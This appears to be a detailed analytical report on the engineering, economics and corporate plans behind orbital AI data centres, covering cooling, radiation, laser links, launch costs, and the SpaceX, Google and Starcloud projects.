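The link to the ground is a bottleneck. NASA showed in 2023 that a laser could carry 200 gigabits per second between a satellite and a ground station. Turyshev calculates that such a link would average about 26 gigabits per second, because the satellite is in view of a station for perhaps a fifth of the time and clouds sometimes block the beam. That would limit a satellite with a megawatt of chips to transferring about 15 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour of computing.

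A chatbot would stay far below this limit. If an answer uses a third of a watt-hour and fills five kilobytes, a kilowatt-hour produces 3,000 answers, or 15 megabytes, about a thousandth of what the link can carry. Services that constantly move large files to and from the ground would exceed the limit, and a developer would have to load training data in advance. Turyshev thinks the first useful orbital computers will process data that satellites collect, because they can send down the results instead of the raw images.

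### The heat problem

A ground data centre passes its heat to air or water. In a vacuum, a satellite can only radiate it away. For an ideal radiator, physicists use the Stefan–Boltzmann law,

P = AσT⁴,

where P is the heat radiated in watts, A the emitting surface in square metres, T its temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 370 K, or 97 °C, each square metre gives off 1,063 watts, so 100 kW needs about 94 square metres. At 330 K, or 57 °C, each gives off 672 watts, and the same 100 kW needs about 149. A flat panel that radiates from both faces can be half that size.

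The heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a cooler radiator has to be much larger to emit the same heat. Musk has said that AI chips can operate at 370 K, but the radiator has to be cooler than the chips because heat flows only from hot to cold. To make the radiator smaller, engineers must run the chips hotter or reduce the temperature drop between the chips and the radiator.

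Real radiators also shed less heat than ideal ones, because they emit a little less than the formula allows, other parts of the satellite block their view of space, and they absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. Turyshev's base case has 2,500 square metres of radiator for a megawatt of chips, or 250 for every 100 kW.

Van Berkel applied the formula to SpaceX's V2 mini, a Starlink internet satellite. He estimated its panels produce 40 kW, which would require 19 square metres of two-sided radiator at 370 K, but the radiators in pictures look a third to half that size. He suggests the panels may be less efficient than he assumed, or some of the power may go into batteries. Google's estimate for the same satellite is only 28 kW.

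Cooling adds weight to a data centre in orbit, but does not make orbital computing impossible. Radiators from the era of the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so a megawatt would need 77 tonnes of them. Forethought thinks that light carbon-fibre panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut this to between three and six tonnes. Cooling would then make up 2 to 5 per cent of the data centre's total cost. Nobody has deployed radiators this light at the necessary scale. Starcloud, a start-up with one test satellite in orbit, could not run its chip round the clock because of overheating.

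Another design has no separate radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) spreads the chips and the radiating surface over the same area as the solar panels, in units of one to four square metres. A rough calculation shows why this might work. A flat panel that absorbed all 1,361 watts of sunlight falling on each square metre and radiated from both faces like an ideal surface would settle at 331 K, or 58 °C. Passing some of the energy through a chip as electricity first would not change this temperature, because that energy ends up as heat in the same panel. But spreading the chips over hundreds of square metres makes it harder to connect them closely.

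### Google's formation

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. Google wants each link between satellites to carry about 10 terabits per second, roughly a hundred times what Starlink's lasers carry now. Equipment used in data centres on the ground can handle that rate, but it needs hundreds of microwatts of light at the receiver. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so at most 1.6 microwatts would reach a 10 cm wide telescope 5,000 km away.

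Google would therefore fly the satellites very close together. Its example has 81 of them at an altitude of 650 km, all within a kilometre of the central one and roughly 100 to 200 metres from their neighbours. Their orbits would differ slightly but take the same time, so the cluster would stretch and turn during each lap and then return to its original shape without constant thrust. The bulge at the Earth's equator disturbs this pattern, but Google calculates that the satellites could correct for it with little extra fuel. No operator has yet flown so many satellites so close together.

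Google's researchers used off-the-shelf parts to send 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap on a laboratory bench. They showed that such equipment works without a fibre, but the speed was well short of 10 terabits per second. The equipment was also stationary, whereas each satellite in orbit would have to aim its beam to within about a millionth of a radian. Existing satellite lasers do this over much longer distances.

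### What radiation did to Google's chips

The researchers also exposed Google's Trillium TPU chips and the server that controls them to a proton beam at a cyclotron in California. Radiation slowly degrades chips as the dose accumulates, and a single particle can flip a bit. Google expects a dose in orbit of about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over five years, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium. The chips' memory began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad, and one chip reached 15,000 rad without failing permanently.

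Flipped bits were more of a problem. The table gives the average radiation dose between errors of each type, and how often they would therefore occur on one chip or server in orbit.

| Error | Dose per error (rad) | Time between errors at 150 rad a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip gives a wrong result without warning | About 17 | 6 weeks |
| Memory error that stops the job | 44 | 15 weeks |
| Server crash that starts in its memory | 400 | 2.7 years |
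| Server crash that starts in its processor | 450 | 3 years |
| Chip crash | 5,000 | 33 years |

If a chip in orbit answers one question a second, about one answer in three million would contain an undetected error. Google considers this probably acceptable for inference. Training is harder because all the chips contribute to one result. In a run on 10,000 chips, a silent error would occur about every six minutes. Such errors also happen on the ground, and developers can catch some of them, but Google says their effect on training in orbit needs more study.

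These results depend on the shielding, which weighs 27 kg per square metre at a thickness of 10 mm. Turyshev cites a dose of about 5,000 rad over five years behind 3.5 mm of aluminium in a similar orbit, well above the 2,000 rad at which the memory became unreliable. A company would need tougher memory to make its satellites much lighter by leaving out shielding. The beam also contained only protons, whereas cosmic rays include heavier particles.

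### Training in orbit is much harder than inference

Van Berkel compares a ground data centre of about 1 GW, with 8,000 racks, to 8,000 satellites that each carry one rack's worth of chips. Both must train a model with a trillion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. Each rack or satellite holds a copy of the model and processes different text. All 8,000 must then average their corrections to the parameters before they continue, so the speed of training depends on how much data can cross from one half of the network to the other each second.

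On the ground, racks connect through several layers of switches, an arrangement called a Clos network, so that any rack can reach any other by many routes. By van Berkel's figures, 28,800 terabytes can cross the middle each second. A satellite can only aim lasers at a few neighbours: four in a flat grid, or six in a cube. Van Berkel also links opposite edges, and the capacity across the middle is then

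2 × N^(1/2) × B for the flat grid, and 2 × N^(2/3) × B for the cube,

where N is the number of satellites and B the capacity of one link. With 8,000 satellites and links as fast as Starlink's, which carry 12.5 gigabytes per second, this gives 2.2 and 10 terabytes per second.

If the racks or satellites average their corrections to the model after every million tokens (fragments of text), training does about 500,000 calculations for each byte that crosses the middle of the network. Multiplying this ratio by the network's capacity gives the fastest training it could support.

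| Network | Data across the middle (terabytes per second) | Training speed (10¹⁸ calculations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 28,800 | 2,000 |
| Flat grid, Starlink's links | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Cube, Starlink's links | 10 | 5 |
| Flat grid, Google's planned links | 224 | 112 |
| Cube, Google's planned links | 1,000 | 500 |

On the ground, the chips limit training speed, not the network. Using a model he calls crude, Van Berkel estimates that training in orbit would be 400 to 1,800 times slower with Starlink's links and 4 to 18 times slower with the 10-terabit links that Google wants. He warns that the usual averaging methods would slow training further because they send data across the middle of the formation more than once. He also warns that each message would take hundreds of microseconds to cross the formation, compared with about four on the ground.

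A smaller formation would lose less speed, because the number of chips in a flat grid grows faster than the link capacity across its middle. If the 81 satellites in Google's example carried 100 kW each, they would train only about 1.8 times slower than the same chips on the ground, assuming the planned links worked. But they would have just 8 MW of chips, while developers already use tens of megawatts to train a leading model. At the same spacing, a formation of 8,000 satellites would extend about 10 km from its centre. Van Berkel thinks even ten years is optimistic for training leading models in orbit at a competitive cost.

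Inference avoids most of this because a finished model runs on a few racks. Van Berkel expects a trillion-parameter model to fit on one satellite as chips become more efficient, so that satellite could answer users without relying on others. The consultancy Bain also expects orbital data centres to suit inference first. A company could therefore serve customers from orbit and free chips on the ground for training, but for now it could not expect to train its next leading model on satellites alone.

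### The cost of launching a gigawatt

Musk says that satellites could supply 100 watts of computing per kilogram. At that ratio, 1 GW would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, or $15 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the present price on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. Other estimates imply heavier satellites. Starcloud is aiming for 70 watts per kilogram, and Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda who built an open cost calculator, uses 37.

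| Source of the weight estimate | Watts per kg | Tonnes for 1 GW | Launch at $200 per kg ($ billion) | Launch at $1,500 per kg ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 100 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 15 |
| Starcloud's target | 70 | 14,300 | 2.9 | 21 |
| Starlink V2 mini, as Google estimates it | 49 | 20,500 | 4.1 | 31 |
| McCalip | 37 | 27,000 | 5.4 | 41 |
| Turyshev | 17–29 | 34,000–59,000 | 6.8–11.8 | 51–89 |

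The rows are not quite comparable, because the Starlink figure includes all the power the panels produce, whereas Turyshev counts only the power that reaches the chips. Even so, the weight of the satellites can change the launch cost nearly as much as a fall in the launch price from $1,500 to $200.

Van Berkel calls $2 billion modest compared with the $35 billion to $60 billion he gives for building a 1 GW data centre on the ground. That total includes chips, which an orbital data centre also needs. Epoch AI, whose data he used, attributes 60 per cent of the total cost of owning such a data centre to its servers, so moving to orbit could save money only on the other 40 per cent. The saving from free sunlight is also fairly small. By van Berkel's figures, energy for 1 GW on the ground costs about $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over a satellite's five-year life.

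SpaceX would pay less for launches than Google. According to *Crunching the numbers*, a launch costs SpaceX about a quarter of what it charges customers, or about $375 per kilogram on Falcon Heavy. If the satellites weigh what Musk says, xAI could launch 1 GW of data centres for about $3.8 billion, although SpaceX could not sell those launches to other customers.

### How launch might become cheap

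Google's forecast of $200 per kilogram by about 2035 comes from a learning curve. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time total output doubles. Google's researchers plotted SpaceX's prices against the total mass it had launched, and found that the price fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling. They started from Falcon Heavy's introduction, at about $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched, which gives

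price = 1,800 × 0.8^d, with d = log₂(M/400),

where M is the total mass launched in tonnes and d the number of doublings. The price reaches $200 after almost ten doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes. Starship, SpaceX's new and much larger rocket, would have to fly about 1,800 times with 200 tonnes on board, or 180 times a year for ten years. SpaceX launched its smaller Falcon rockets about that often in 2025. With 72 per cent less mass, the price would still fall to about $300.

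Google found learning rates between 18 and 24 per cent, depending on which prices and starting points it used. If only the rate changed, SpaceX would have to launch 860,000 tonnes at 18 per cent and about 100,000 tonnes at 24 per cent. The flight numbers in Universe Today's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* imply a payload of about 100 tonnes per Starship, which would double the number of flights Google calculated.

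Prices have also lagged behind the curve since Falcon Heavy's introduction. More than 10,000 Starlink satellites are now in orbit. Even if each weighed only as much as the earliest version, they would bring the total mass launched past 3,000 tonnes. The curve predicts a price of about $940 per kilogram at that point, well below $1,500. SpaceX's costs may have followed the curve, with little competition to force its prices down to match. That would help xAI but not Google, which has to pay SpaceX's price or find another rocket.

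The researchers based a second estimate on Starship's planned design. If SpaceX could use each part ten times, a launch would cost it no more than about $60 per kilogram, and customers would pay less than $250 per kilogram even with a 75 per cent profit margin. With a hundred uses, SpaceX's cost could fall to $15 per kilogram. This method depends less on the total mass launched, but it assumes that Starship will be as reusable as SpaceX intends.

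The learning curve also requires someone to pay for launches before the price has fallen. Google's researchers think launched mass is unlikely to grow fast enough unless companies other than SpaceX put up large constellations, and they suggest AI satellites as one source of demand. At Starlink's ratio of mass to power, 370,000 tonnes would be enough for 18 GW of orbital data centres, more than the roughly 12 GW of Nvidia capacity that OpenAI has or plans. Companies would have to launch much of that mass before the price reached $200 per kilogram.

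### Comparing launch costs with electricity bills

Google then calculated the cost of launching a satellite like the Starlink V2 mini, which weighs 575 kg and produces about 28 kW. At $200 per kilogram, the launch would cost $115,000, or about $810 per kilowatt-year over a five-year life. Electricity for American data centres costs $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt-year. At $3,600 per kilogram, which Google gives as the present price on Falcon 9, the launch would cost $14,700 per kilowatt-year.

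The comparison sets the cost of launching a power supply against the cost of buying electricity. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite and the ground data centre's buildings, and in the paper's words "does not constitute a full economic analysis". McCalip estimates that present Starlink satellites cost about $22 per watt to build. Over five years that is $4,400 per kilowatt-year, more than five times Google's figure of $810 for launch. A launch price of $200 per kilogram would therefore remove one obstacle but not make orbital computing as cheap as computing on the ground.

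### McCalip's calculator and other full comparisons

McCalip's calculator estimates the cost of building a 1 GW data centre and running it for five years. In July 2026 it gave $51.1 billion for orbit and $15.9 billion for the ground, according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. The totals were the same in March, when *Crunching the numbers* set out the assumptions. The calculator assumes that launch costs $500 per kilogram, only a third of Falcon Heavy's price, and that the satellites provide 37 watts per kilogram, cost $22 per watt and are in sunlight 98 per cent of the time. It also assumes that 9 per cent of the chips fail each year.

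Both totals leave out the chips, which cost another $15 billion to $30 billion in either place. With chips, the total is $66 billion to $81 billion in orbit and $31 billion to $46 billion on the ground. The gap is still $35 billion, but orbit is about twice as expensive instead of more than three times. Estimates of how many times more orbit costs therefore mean little unless we know whether they include chips.

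Two consultancies also find that data centres currently cost much more in orbit than on the ground. BCG estimates that they cost 2.5 to 3 times as much and thinks they are unlikely to compete on cost, though they could be technically feasible at scale within five to ten years. Wood Mackenzie estimates that 1 GW of capacity in orbit would cost $170 billion, three times the cost on the ground, according to Mint's *SpaceX’s $2.9 trillion value is built on AI data centers*. About $100 billion of that is for satellites and launch.

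Wood Mackenzie estimates that launch costs need to fall by 70 per cent for orbit to be competitive, but on these figures that cannot be enough alone. Even if satellites and launch were both free, $70 billion would remain, which is more than $57 billion, a third of the $170 billion. The firm must expect other savings or think that customers would accept a higher price.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

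*Crunching the numbers* changed McCalip's inputs to match what Starcloud expects. The ground data centre stays at $15.9 billion throughout.

| Launch price per kg | Watts per kg | Satellite cost per watt | Chips that fail each year | Orbital total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 37 | $22 | 9% | 51.1 |
| $500 | 70 | $5 | 9% | 16.7 |
| $200 | 70 | $5 | 9% | 12.1 |
| $200 | 70 | $5 | 5% | 11.1 |

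Most of the difference comes from the cost of building the satellites. At $22 per watt, 1 GW of satellites costs $22 billion before launch, so in McCalip's original case orbit would cost more than the ground even if launch were free. At $5 per watt, the satellites cost $5 billion. Lighter satellites save another $6.4 billion in launch costs, and cutting the launch price from $500 to $200 after that saves $4.3 billion.

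The figure of $5 per watt comes from Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, whose company depends on investors believing it. He argues, reasonably, that AI satellites can do without the expensive antennas that Starlink needs to reach customers on the ground. But some satellites would still have to send results down to Earth, and nobody has yet built AI satellites in large numbers at this price.

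Turyshev's calculation shows that the cost of an orbital data centre relative to one on the ground depends heavily on the satellite's weight. He estimates that a ground data centre's buildings, power and cooling cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding chips. To match that, a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. Starcloud's targets imply $350 per kilogram to build and $200 to launch. At Starcloud's own weight of about 14 kg per kilowatt, the total is $7,900 per kilowatt, below Turyshev's range for ground data centres. At 40 kg per kilowatt, it is $22,000, near the middle of the range.

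A short life raises the cost of everything on board. If satellites are lost at a rate λ per year during a mission of T years, Turyshev multiplies the cost of each unit of computing by

λT/(1 − e^(−λT)).

A loss rate of 10 per cent a year over five years raises the cost by 27 per cent, and a rate of 20 per cent raises it by 58 per cent. Even a satellite that survives falls behind newer models. Chips on the ground become obsolete just as fast, but their owner can replace them and keep the building and the power connection. A satellite's solar panels and radiators normally burn up with its old chips.

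If the satellites have the weight Musk gives and last five years, each gigawatt of capacity would send about 2,000 tonnes of old satellites into the atmosphere a year. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes a year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5 degrees and affected the ozone hole. An operator would not pay for that damage, so it does not appear in these cost comparisons.

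Failed chips are another cost of having no technicians. If 9 per cent fail each year, 62 per cent still work after five years, and an average of about 80 per cent work over the period. To deliver 1 GW on average, an operator would have to launch about 25 per cent more satellites than if no chips failed. The extra chips alone would cost $3.8 billion to $7.5 billion, at least as much as orbit's $3.8 billion advantage in the third row of the table. McCalip's totals leave out chips both in orbit and on the ground. Ground operators also have to buy replacements, so the true difference is smaller. On the ground, though, a new chip can use the failed one's power and cooling, while in orbit that equipment may go to waste.

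*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) examines a system in which robots could make repairs by swapping standard parts. They would have to make hundreds of swaps a year for each megawatt, or hundreds of thousands for 1 GW. According to Universe Today, Turyshev found that replacing only the computing modules, rather than the whole spacecraft, would cut the weight of cargo by 43 per cent but the cost per calculation by only 10 per cent, because new processors and memory are so expensive. Supplying 1 GW with new modules would still take 12,000 tonnes of cargo a year.

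Expensive chips also make delay costly. A company has to install the chips in a satellite, test it, and wait for a launch before it can earn anything from them. On Alphabet's six-year depreciation schedule for servers, chips worth $15 billion to $30 billion lose $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion of their value in six months. Chips for a ground data centre lose value in the same way if they arrive before its power connection.

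The cost on the ground could also change. McCalip assumes that the ground data centre burns natural gas. Solar power might save $1 billion to $2 billion, and construction could be cheaper outside America. But at $40,000 per kilowatt, the top of Turyshev's range, buildings, power and cooling for 1 GW would cost $40 billion. With McCalip's original assumptions, 1 GW of satellites would cost $35.5 billion to build and launch, and $51.1 billion including spares and running costs.

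## Orbital projects so far: filings, prospectuses and test flights

SpaceX has US permission to launch a million computing satellites but has not yet launched any. Google has announced three test satellites and has one in orbit. Amazon and OpenAI have announced none.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX applied for its million satellites at the end of January 2026 and took over xAI on 2 February. Musk, who controlled both companies, presented orbital computing as the reason for the merger. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes his announcement: "Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale." A few weeks earlier, according to *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he had told the World Economic Forum that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within two years, or three at the latest.

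The merger also had a more immediate benefit for xAI, which could use Starlink's profits and the money from SpaceX's stock-market listing to build data centres on the ground. In 2025 the AI business, which includes X, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion, while Starlink and the rest of SpaceX's connectivity business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI's need for cash could explain the merger even if SpaceX never launched an AI satellite.

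Musk's memo on the merger described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per tonne, to add 100 GW annually. SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes on 170 flights in 2025. If all of that had been AI satellites with the 100 kW per tonne Musk hopes for, they would have provided about 0.22 GW, less than a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The first satellite design, AI1, has 120 kW of computing and is wider than a Boeing 747, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* lists a span of 70 to 75 metres, 110 square metres of radiators and solar panels that produce up to 250 kW. A million of these satellites would provide 120 GW of computing, more than twice the average power use of all the world's data centres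 in 2025.

At Musk's figure of 100 watts per kilogram, AI1 would weigh 1.2 tonnes. A complete rack of Nvidia's previous generation weighs about 1.4 tonnes without any solar panels or radiators, so SpaceX would have to strip the rack down drastically. Musk said on an earnings call in August that the company was doing so. According to the transcript (SpaceX, 2026), the satellite would be an optimised version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 processors. SpaceX plans to use the simplified design on the ground too, so some of the development work could be useful even without a launch.

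Processors are another obstacle. The first 100,000 satellites would need about 7.2 million processors, more than 30 times as many as Colossus 1 has. SpaceX buys its AI processors without long-term contracts and wants to make some of its own at a planned plant called Terafab. It has a framework agreement with Tesla for the plant, but neither Tesla nor the chip maker Intel has to stay in the project. In August Musk said that SpaceX would build only with Nvidia's chips, so Terafab seems unlikely to supply the first satellites.

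SpaceX has also given different launch dates. Its listing documents said it expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*. In August Musk said launches would start in 2027. For his World Economic Forum forecast to hold, orbit must be the cheapest place for AI by January 2029. If the first satellites went up in 2028, SpaceX would have at most about a year to make orbit cheaper than data centres on the ground.

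### The risk factors in the prospectus

SpaceX's prospectus describes orbital computing far more cautiously than Musk does. In the version filed on 1 June, the company warned that orbital computing and several other projects, including human augmentation and travel to Mars, "may not achieve commercial viability". That warning alone is weak evidence that SpaceX doubts the plan, because American securities law requires companies selling shares to the public to describe the risks. Reuters notes that such warnings also help protect a company from later legal claims. SpaceX's lawyers therefore have good reason to include even remote risks.

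The more specific statements are better evidence, because they describe what SpaceX has and what its plan needs:

- AI satellites in large numbers "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". Without it, SpaceX could still launch some early ones, but more slowly and at higher cost.
- SpaceX needs "significantly more" AI chips than it can currently get.
- Its satellites have shorter useful lives than the computers they would carry, so it might have to discard working chips.
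- The plan depends partly on solar power in orbit being cheaper than energy on the ground. A breakthrough in nuclear power could weaken the case for it, and so could slower growth in demand for AI.

The part of SpaceX's general warning that Reuters quoted from an April draft covered orbital computing and industry in space. By June, as the listing approached, SpaceX had added large-scale AI chip production.

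SpaceX states in one of its risk factors that nobody had ever operated, or tried to operate, AI computing in orbit. As written, this is wrong, because Starcloud had already launched an Nvidia H100 processor in 2025 and used it to run Gemma, one of Google's open models, according to Information Age's *Pings in space*. SpaceX may have meant a full data centre.

Starship has made progress since the prospectus. SpaceX made two successful flights of the rocket's third version in the three months before the August call. By late November it had caught a returning Starship with the mechanical arms of its Texas launch tower, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The booster, the rocket's lower stage, had exploded a day earlier, so SpaceX did not recover both parts. It still has to show that it can routinely recover both and fly them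 again soon afterwards.

The prospectus also shows that Musk has a personal interest in orbital computing. He will receive about 302 million shares in stages if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes data centres away from Earth that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year". At the share price on 25 November, they would be worth about $38 billion. But 100 terawatts is more than 800 times what a million AI1 satellites would provide, so the award does little to explain the first few launches.

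### What the FCC approved

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio in the United States, approved SpaceX's application for its Starmind constellation on 25 November 2026. The satellites would communicate mainly by laser, and the approval covers backup radio links and emergency signals for tracking and controlling them, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*.

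SpaceX still has to coordinate its use of one frequency band with federal agencies. It wants to put satellites at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km, but must give the FCC more information about debris before using orbits above 600 km.

| Deadline | Satellites SpaceX must have in operation |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

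SpaceX could lose the authorisation if it misses a deadline. The first is easy to meet, since it allows seven years to launch one satellite. But between the second and third deadlines, SpaceX would have to add 400,000 satellites in about three years, or some 365 a day. At the end of June 2026, after seven years of launches, it had about 10,200 working Starlink satellites.

### Debris, astronomy and the atmosphere

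The satellite operator Viasat, the American Astronomical Society and Amazon's satellite subsidiary, Kuiper Systems, all asked the FCC to reject the application, but the FCC refused. According to the Los Angeles Times, their concerns included collisions, satellites that fail before their owner can dispose of them, and injuries from falling debris. SpaceX promised to put each satellite into a lower orbit first and raise it only after checking that it works.

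That check would catch satellites that arrive broken, but not those that fail later. If 1 per cent of Starmind's million satellites failed and SpaceX could no longer steer them, 10,000 uncontrolled objects would be in orbit, compared with about 17,000 working satellites today. Debris from one collision can cause others, and in the worst case a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome could make some orbits unusable. The danger is greater above 600 km, where the air is so thin that a dead satellite can take decades to fall.

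Astronomers object because satellites reflect sunlight and leave bright streaks across telescope images. The American Astronomical Society feared that the constellation would disrupt ground-based observations, and the astrophysicist Adam Becker told TechRadar that any serious attempt to build it would "further pollute the night sky". Low orbits reduce the debris problem but do not eliminate this interference with astronomy.

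The effect on the atmosphere could also be large. If each satellite weighs 1.2 tonnes and lasts five years, a full constellation would send 240,000 tonnes of old hardware into the atmosphere a year. That is 24 times the amount that affected temperatures and ozone in the simulation van Berkel cites. Nobody has simulated Starmind's design, and the effect would depend on its materials, so this comparison shows only that the question is serious. SpaceX says in its prospectus that growing concern about rocket launches polluting the upper atmosphere could lead to new regulation.

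### Google's test satellite

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 with Planet, which operates Earth-imaging satellites. SpaceX, in which Alphabet owns a stake, launched one of them early, on 1 October 2026. The refrigerator-sized satellite flew on a Falcon 9 with more than 100 other spacecraft.

The satellite carries four Google TPUs but can run only one at a time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a chip must stop after 15 minutes to cool. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, gives about 20 minutes and attributes the limit to the chip's power needs. Both explanations are plausible on a satellite that generates at most 1 kW. Google also has to schedule sessions for when the satellite can reach a ground station, according to Business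 Today's *Google's AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip*.

Google announced its first result on 30 October, after about three weeks of powering up and checking the equipment. The satellite received a prompt, ran Gemma 4 on one of the TPUs and sent back a haiku about being in space. It also wrote limericks and reported on the state of its own systems. The test shows that the chip survived the launch and can run a model in orbit. Information Age overstates the result in claiming that the test confirmed that large AI data centres in space are viable.

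Over the year of tests, Google will measure how the chips cope with heat and radiation. Its proton-beam tests on the ground suggested that a chip running constantly would give a wrong result without warning about once every six weeks. If the satellite ran one chip for 20 minutes of each 95-minute orbit, Google could expect only about two such errors in that year, too few to measure the rate accurately. The flight could still reveal a much higher rate, or faults that the proton beam did not cause.

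One satellite also cannot test the close formation and fast laser links that Google's design depends on. In 2027, Google plans to launch a pair of satellites with more power and a laser link between them. That would test a single link, whereas the example in its research paper has 81 satellites.

Google calls Suncatcher a long-term research project and is designing it for a time in the 2030s when orbital computing might be profitable. Its schedule is much slower than Musk's, although both plans depend on Starship becoming fully and rapidly reusable.

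### Amazon's objections and Blue Origin's plan

Amazon has used its FCC filings on orbital computing to oppose SpaceX's proposal for a million satellites. It called the proposal a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and complained that SpaceX gave too little detail about the satellites' design and deployment. The criticism has some merit, since the later deadlines require SpaceX to launch hundreds of satellites a day. But Amazon Leo competes with Starlink, so Amazon would have reason to oppose a large new SpaceX constellation even if the application were flawless.

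Matt Garman, who runs AWS, told a Cisco conference in February 2026 that orbital data centres were far from reality because there were not enough rockets and launching was too expensive. That fits Amazon's spending, which is going into data centres on the ground.

Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, applied to the FCC in March 2026 to launch 51,600 computing satellites under the name Project Sunrise. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called November's approval for SpaceX a historic first, so Blue Origin was presumably still waiting for a decision.

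Bezos expects orbital computing to take longer than Musk does. At a conference in Turin in October 2025, he predicted gigawatt-scale data centres in orbit within 10 to 20 years and said they would eventually be cheaper than those on the ground. The early end of that range, 2035, is more than six years after Musk's latest date for orbit to become the cheapest place for AI.

### OpenAI's interest in rockets

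Altman has both explored orbital computing and mocked it. In July 2025 he speculated on a podcast that data centres might eventually go into space. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in December 2025 that he had approached Stoke Space, a start-up developing a reusable rocket, during the summer. According to the report, one proposal was for OpenAI to gain a controlling stake through a series of investments, but the talks were no longer active.

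In February 2026 Altman told an audience in New Delhi that putting data centres in space was "ridiculous" in current conditions. He cited launch costs and the difficulty of repairing a broken chip, and said orbital data centres would not matter at scale this decade. He thought they might make sense later, which is consistent with his earlier interest in a rocket company. Altman was not a neutral judge, because Musk, his opponent in court, had just used the plan for orbital data centres to justify the merger with xAI.

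### Plans, hardware and money

Even a start-up can run a first test in orbit. Starcloud launched a standard Nvidia processor and ran a model on it almost a year before Google did so with a TPU. Starcloud plans to launch a second spacecraft in 2027 and, according to The Vanguard USA, expects to run inference on individual satellites, which avoids the fast links between satellites that Google needs. SpaceX's satellites would have laser links, but would probably orbit too far apart to share work effectively.

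The larger companies' spending is much harder to find out. SpaceX's accounts divide the company into space, connectivity and AI, with no separate line for orbital computing. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX put about $15.8 billion of its capital expenditure into AI computing infrastructure, and it had no AI satellites in orbit. The remaining $2.6 billion covered Starship, launch sites, other satellites and ground stations. Starship's research costs are extra, but we cannot count them as spending on orbital data centres because SpaceX also needs the rocket for Starlink.

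In the table, SpaceX's announced capacity assumes that every satellite carries 120 kW of computing.

| Company | Filed or announced | Agreements reported | Launched by late November 2026 | Money known to be committed to orbital computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI | Up to 1 million satellites, about 120 GW | Framework agreement with Tesla for Terafab | None | No separate figure |
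| Google | Two more test satellites in 2027 | Partnership with Planet | One satellite with four TPUs and 1 kW of power | No separate figure |
| Amazon | None | None known | None | None known |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 satellites | None known | None | No separate figure |
| OpenAI | None | None; reported talks with Stoke Space ended | None | None known |
| Starcloud | Second spacecraft in 2027 | None known | One satellite with one Nvidia H100 | No separate figure |

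## Why a company might build in orbit before it is cheaper

By most estimates, a data centre in orbit would still cost far more than one on the ground, yet Google has a test satellite in orbit and SpaceX has permission for a million satellites. A company might build early to get capacity sooner, to learn whether the idea works, to claim orbits and radio frequencies, or to use rockets it already owns. It might also want to impress investors, or to protect itself in case a rival succeeds. Several of these reasons could apply at once, but each would lead a company to act differently.

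### Delays on the ground

A company that is short of computing power may pay extra to get it sooner. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to critics of its proposed million satellites, argues that regular Starship launches would let orbital computing grow with "unprecedented scale and speed compared to terrestrial buildouts".

Data centres on the ground can face long waits for grid power, as Texas shows. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited them all, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 per cent of them came from data centres. It postponed the study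 that would have determined how much power the first batch of projects could have. The order has no end date and sets no criteria for passing the audit, according to National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit*. The same article reports that nobody expects developers to build all 474 GW, because many requests are speculative. The requests therefore overstate the demand for power, but serious projects still have to wait.

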